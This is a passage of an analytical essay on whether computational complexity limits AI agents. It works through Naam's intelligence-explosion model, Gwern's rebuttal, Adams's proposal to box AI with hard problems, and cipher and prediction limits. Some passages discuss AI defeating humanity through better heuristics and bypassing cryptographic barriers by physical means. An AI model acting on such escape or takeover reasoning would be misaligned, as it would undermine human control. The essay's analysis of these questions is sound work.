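The claim is sound in general for a single token, but the examples don't support it well. The first is to list all $n^k$ strings of $k$ tokens from a set of $n$. A model does a new round of computation for each token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of the list. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't correctly state the number of such strings, but that only requires calculating $n^k$.

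Another example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the school method. A prompt containing the matrices is at least $2n^2$ tokens long, so for $n = 100$, $N^2$ is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes a million steps. Generating even one token therefore involves more than enough computation to multiply the matrices, whether or not the model uses it for that.

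The example given for checking is a claimed shortest tour of 20 cities. Comparing it with every other tour means checking about $6 \times 10^{16}$ of them. But a standard method that stores the best partial tours needs only about 400 million steps, and the programs that proved the tour of South Korean bars optimal handle far larger maps. The larger number applies only if the checker uses no clever method.

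Sikka and Sikka also doubt that reasoning models, which write many intermediate tokens before they answer, escape the limit. This is partly because a single step may need more computation than the model does per token. But any computation can be split into very small steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it may write polynomially many intermediate tokens. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the weights needed to do this.

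Their other reason is that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many tasks. This is true of tasks with very long answers, such as the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. Sikka and Sikka cite a 2025 study by researchers at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the puzzle. In a response, Alex Lawsen reported from small tests that models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. Models are still likely to make mistakes in long chains of steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. The time hierarchy theorem has no bearing on this reliability, which can improve with training.

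External tools weaken the argument about agents further. Sikka and Sikka mention combining a language model with other components as one way to reduce the problem. An agent that writes a program and runs it on an ordinary computer can use as much computation as the computer provides, and many software agents already do this. If P differs from NP, such an agent will still fail on some large instances of the travelling salesman problem, but so would a person using the same computer.

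## What complexity theory implies for capable AI agents

Some writers accept that people can build capable AI agents, but argue that hard problems will keep those agents from far surpassing humans. If these writers are right, step 5 of the structure argument is wrong, because worst-case theorems would limit agents substantially.

### Naam's feedback loop

Ramez Naam made this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever smarter AIs in less and less time. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he objects that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. For example, computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists can exactly simulate only molecules with very few electrons. Even the fastest and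 crudest approximations take time that grows as $N^2$ with the size $N$ of the system.

Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes effort proportional to $N^2$. Let a human team have level 1 and the AI it builds have level 2. His original post concluded that this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The AI can put in twice the team's effort and so reach a level $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as high, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2. But this calculation applies the $\sqrt{2}$ gain to the team's own level of 1, although the team had already built a mind at level 2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that an AI could always get a successor as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

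Naam corrected the figure in an updated version of the post. If $c_k$ is the level of the $k$-th designer and the team has $c_0 = 1$, his model amounts to

$$c_{k+1} = 2\sqrt{c_k}$$

The levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4. The first AI builds one that is 41% better, which builds one that is 19% better, and all the later improvements together only double the first AI's intelligence. If the effort grows as $N^a$ instead, the levels approach $2^{a/(a-1)}$:

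| Effort to design a mind of level $N$ | Highest level (team = 1) |
|---|---|
| $N^{1.1}$ | 2,048 |
| $N^{1.5}$ | 8 |
| $N^2$ | 4 |
| $N^3$ | 2.8 |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. Improvement levels off for every exponent above 1, but an AI with 2,048 times the ability of the team that built it would change the world, and one with four times the ability might too. Gwern similarly points out that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of an intelligence explosion, required only that the process end well above the human level, not that growth be endless.

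Naam gives no evidence that the exponent is 2, or that designing minds resembles simulating molecules. His model doesn't involve NP-hardness, because $N^2$ is a polynomial. Hertling's reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilizations, because the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

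In the model, every generation also has the same amount of hardware. If research effort is instead the designer's level times the available computing power, and computing power doubles with each generation, the levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, even though the effort needed still grows as $N^2$. Naam's example of the chip maker Intel fits this version better than his own. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. He notes that the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, whereas in his model progress levels off. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So returns did diminish, and the industry made up for it by spending more.

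Whether AI could make up for diminishing returns on fixed hardware depends on how much each doubling of research effort improves the software. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* explains that progress speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles. In Naam's model, doubling the effort yields only half a doubling of efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the same threshold and argues that companies could soon run far more automated AI researchers than there are leading human ones. That would increase research effort enormously, but only once unless returns are above the threshold.

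The evidence on AI speeding up AI research is mixed. In September 2026, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he expects very fast progress anyway. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where its models succeeded without help 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had put the corresponding length for coding tasks at about three hours for another leading model, though Naam acknowledges that these are different kinds of task. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report's guess that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the AI company Anthropic's progress is due to AI. The report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure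 of capability. The two findings are compatible, because a model that often needs help can still save researchers a lot of time.

### From hard problems to weak agents

Gwern rebuilds Naam's reasoning as a general argument about everything an AI might do. Its main premises are:

1. Most tasks that agents need to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
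4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It would follow that even AIs better than people at everything would change little. Naam claimed less, writing that human-level digital minds would be "a pretty tremendous thing". The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold came closer when he argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear a lack of work. Gwern replies that Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well, chess and Go, are computationally hard too.

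The first two premises treat worst-case theorems about exact answers as if they covered every task. Gwern uses sorting to show how an agent can do better. A program that can only compare items needs about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, which for a billion items is about 30 billion. But if the items are people's ages, a program can keep one counter for each age from 0 to 120 and go through the list once. The lower bound is still true, but it doesn't apply to a program designed for the kind of data it will receive.

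Other items on Gwern's list of ways around hardness are less persuasive. Randomized algorithms are often simpler and faster, but most theorists think they save at most a polynomial factor. Gwern also mentions quantum simulation of molecules while discussing constant factors, the part of the running time that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But the advantage of quantum simulation would come from a running time that grows more slowly with the size of the problem, since each operation is slower on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one.

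### What a million times more computing buys

The third premise assumes that agents have roughly equal speed and resources. If an agent gets a million times more computing power, the largest instance it can solve grows by $\log_b 10^6$ elements when its method takes $b^n$ steps, and by a factor of $10^{6/k}$ when its method takes $n^k$ steps.

| Steps | Gain in problem size | Example |
|---|---|---|
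| $2^n$ | 20 more elements | trying every true/false assignment |
| $1.05^n$ | 283 more elements | a good heuristic |
| $n^7$ | about 7 times as large | accurate quantum chemistry |
| $n^2$ | 1,000 times as large | the crudest chemistry approximations |

The $n^7$ scaling is for the method that chemists usually treat as their standard of accuracy. A group that could handle 20 atoms would be able to handle about 140.

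The same calculation applies to faster code and specialised chips. Gwern says these can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, enough to increase the input size several times. This is true for polynomial methods. If a program's time grows as $n^2$, running it 1,000 times faster lets it handle inputs 32 times as large. With a $2^n$ method, the same speedup adds only ten elements. Taking over more of the world's computers would not help such a method much either. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations since it began, and a $2^n$ method would use all of them on an instance with 399 elements.

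The third premise is therefore right about exact solutions if the only known methods take about $2^n$ steps. But agents may still be far from equal, because they may know different methods. If two agents can each run $10^{12}$ steps, the one with a $2^n$ method can solve instances with up to about 40 elements, and the one with a $1.05^n$ method can solve instances with up to about 566. Giving the first agent a million times more computing power raises its limit only to about 60. Both methods take exponential time, so either agent's performance is compatible with P ≠ NP. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only have better heuristics than evolution gave us.

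### When small advantages matter

Chess shows why the fourth premise can fail. Nobody can solve chess exactly, and neither a grandmaster nor a program comes close to perfect play. Gwern compares the peak rating of the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, about 2,882, with the 3,358 of the program Komodo in 2016. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94$$

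points per game. Ignoring draws, it would win a match of five games 99.8% of the time. The program has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, and how far both of them are from perfect play doesn't matter.

Gwern also compares the brains of cats and humans. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, 113 times as many. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet and cats have not. Some of that success came from writing and cooperation rather than from individual brains, so it is weak evidence about the returns to raw intelligence. But an AI could also use writing and cooperation, and unlike a person it could be copied. Training a top Go player takes 15 years or more, while running another copy of a Go program takes only another computer.

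Returns do diminish where nobody is competing and a good answer is already available. Gwern writes that a shipping company would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its routes. This is plausible if that much inefficiency is left. The tour of 1.9 million cities is within 0.05% of the shortest, so even an all-powerful planner could shorten it by at most 0.05%. Nobody can tell from complexity theory which of these situations an agent is in.

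The fifth premise doesn't account for how small advantages compound. If two investors start with the same amount and reinvest everything, one who earns 1% a year more than the other will have 2.7 times as much after a century.

### Boxed in by hardness

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that hard problems are good for AI safety. Nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", he says, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have a technical definition, and theorems about it apply to every possible solver, however clever. Cryptographers use hard problems to protect messages, and Adams wants people to use them to build barriers around AI too. Even without such barriers, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AIs, as they limit people. He admits that he has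 not worked out how to apply cryptography to AI safety.

Adams is right that cleverness alone doesn't decrypt a properly encrypted message, assuming the cipher is sound. His claim about natural problems is weaker. One of his examples is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. It is NP-complete, but like subset sum it is easy if the numbers are small. For 100 items and a suitcase limit of 23 kilograms, measured in grams, a table with one entry for each item and weight has 2.3 million entries, which a laptop can fill almost instantly. Solvers also often do well on his other two examples, the travelling salesman problem and SAT.

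The limits that complexity theory places on AIs also apply to people. Even if hard problems limited both equally, AIs could still be faster and far more numerous.

A more moderate view treats complexity as a soft limit. Seating wedding guests and scheduling exams involve NP-hard problems, and people usually accept the first decent answer. A language model tends to give a better answer when it spends longer on such a problem, but each further improvement may take several times as much computing as the last, and at some point the user stops paying for more. This view reasonably explains why perfect answers are expensive. It applies less to an agent that can pass the problem to a specialised solver, or when a good answer is enough, as it usually is for a seating plan.

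### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach the much stronger conclusion that artificial general intelligence is impossible, without using complexity theory. They say their argument concerns the availability of models, not speed or hardware. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that keeps changing and depends on its surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially.

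The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Their non-ergodic example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% per round. But a player who wins as often as she loses also loses 10% of her wealth every two rounds, because $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 131 times the initial amount, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of hers.

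Machine learning assumes that a program will meet the same distribution of situations it trained on. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never provides such a distribution, because past behaviour doesn't determine future behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's conjecture that the long history of living things leaves patterns a program can learn. Landgrebe and Smith also start from that history, but they expect it to keep producing situations without precedent.

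Landgrebe and Smith's example undermines the step from "non-ergodic" to "impossible to model", because anyone who knows the rule of the gamble can predict both averages exactly. They say this predictability doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why. Losing a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain, and the same applies to van Rooij and colleagues' point that current methods have no such guarantee.

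It is also unclear whether a capable program needs a full model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith point out that simulating a brain would require the initial state of about $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure. But they also say that brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Brains do this without a complete model of their environment, so a program might not need one either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are useful partial models, which leaves open how good such models can become.

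Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines won't cope with text sequences absent from their training material. AI systems have settled open Erdős problems, whose proofs can't have been in the training data if nobody had found them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics obeys explicit rules and that their claim concerns open-ended settings such as conversation. That defence would be fair, but it leaves many economically important tasks within reach of machines.

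### Where the limits bind

Encryption is the clearest case of a limit that an agent can't overcome by reasoning. A machine that tests $10^{18}$ keys per second would need about $10^{13}$ years to try every 128-bit key. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years, and the key's owner can cancel that speedup by adding 20 bits to its length.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, claims that complexity theory places no practical bound on AI. In the comments, the poster expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but asks why this would matter if the AI could take the computer apart. Gwern gives real examples of attackers who bypass a cipher. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the United States National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware in them and tapped the private cables between companies' data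 centres. These methods need physical access or someone's mistake, so an attacker with neither still has to break the cipher.

Designing something to meet a specification is another candidate, if the problem has no structure to exploit. Suppose an enzyme works only if ten particular amino acids are all correct, and a near miss looks no different from any other failure. There are $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, combinations, slightly more than Keefe and Szostak's laboratory searched for proteins that bind ATP. Searching a million times as many would cover only four more amino acids. Recent success with designed proteins suggests that many real targets are easier than this, but nobody knows how many are not. An agent could also run experiments and learn from the failures, as commenters on the forum post pointed out, so it needn't get the design right the first time.

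Long-range prediction of chaotic systems is limited by how precisely the starting state is known, so faster computers don't help. Hassabis gives the orbits of planets as an example of a learnable pattern, but Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun, after 100 million years. Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 60 million years.

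### Changing the problem

An agent that can't solve a problem may be able to replace it with an easier one. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. For unstable systems, Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Sensitivity to small changes makes a system hard to predict, but it also lets a small push have a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel, by steering it through the region where the pulls of the Earth, moon and sun nearly balance.

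This works only if the agent can act on the system and predict it well enough over short periods. Von Neumann's lecture was on the weather, and people still cannot steer storms about 75 years later.

It is also possible that the technology an agent needs to control its surroundings depends on some intractable step. "10 quick takes about AGI" argues that this is unlikely because humans have designed modern processors, which might have seemed to require an impossible amount of trial and error. But processors are a selected example, since we rarely hear about the machines that engineers couldn't design.

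Opponents can also make an agent's problems harder on purpose. Gwern notes that an attacker can slow down a website that uses quicksort by sending it lists in the worst possible order. The usual defence is to split each list around a randomly chosen element, so the attacker can't know in advance which lists will be slow.
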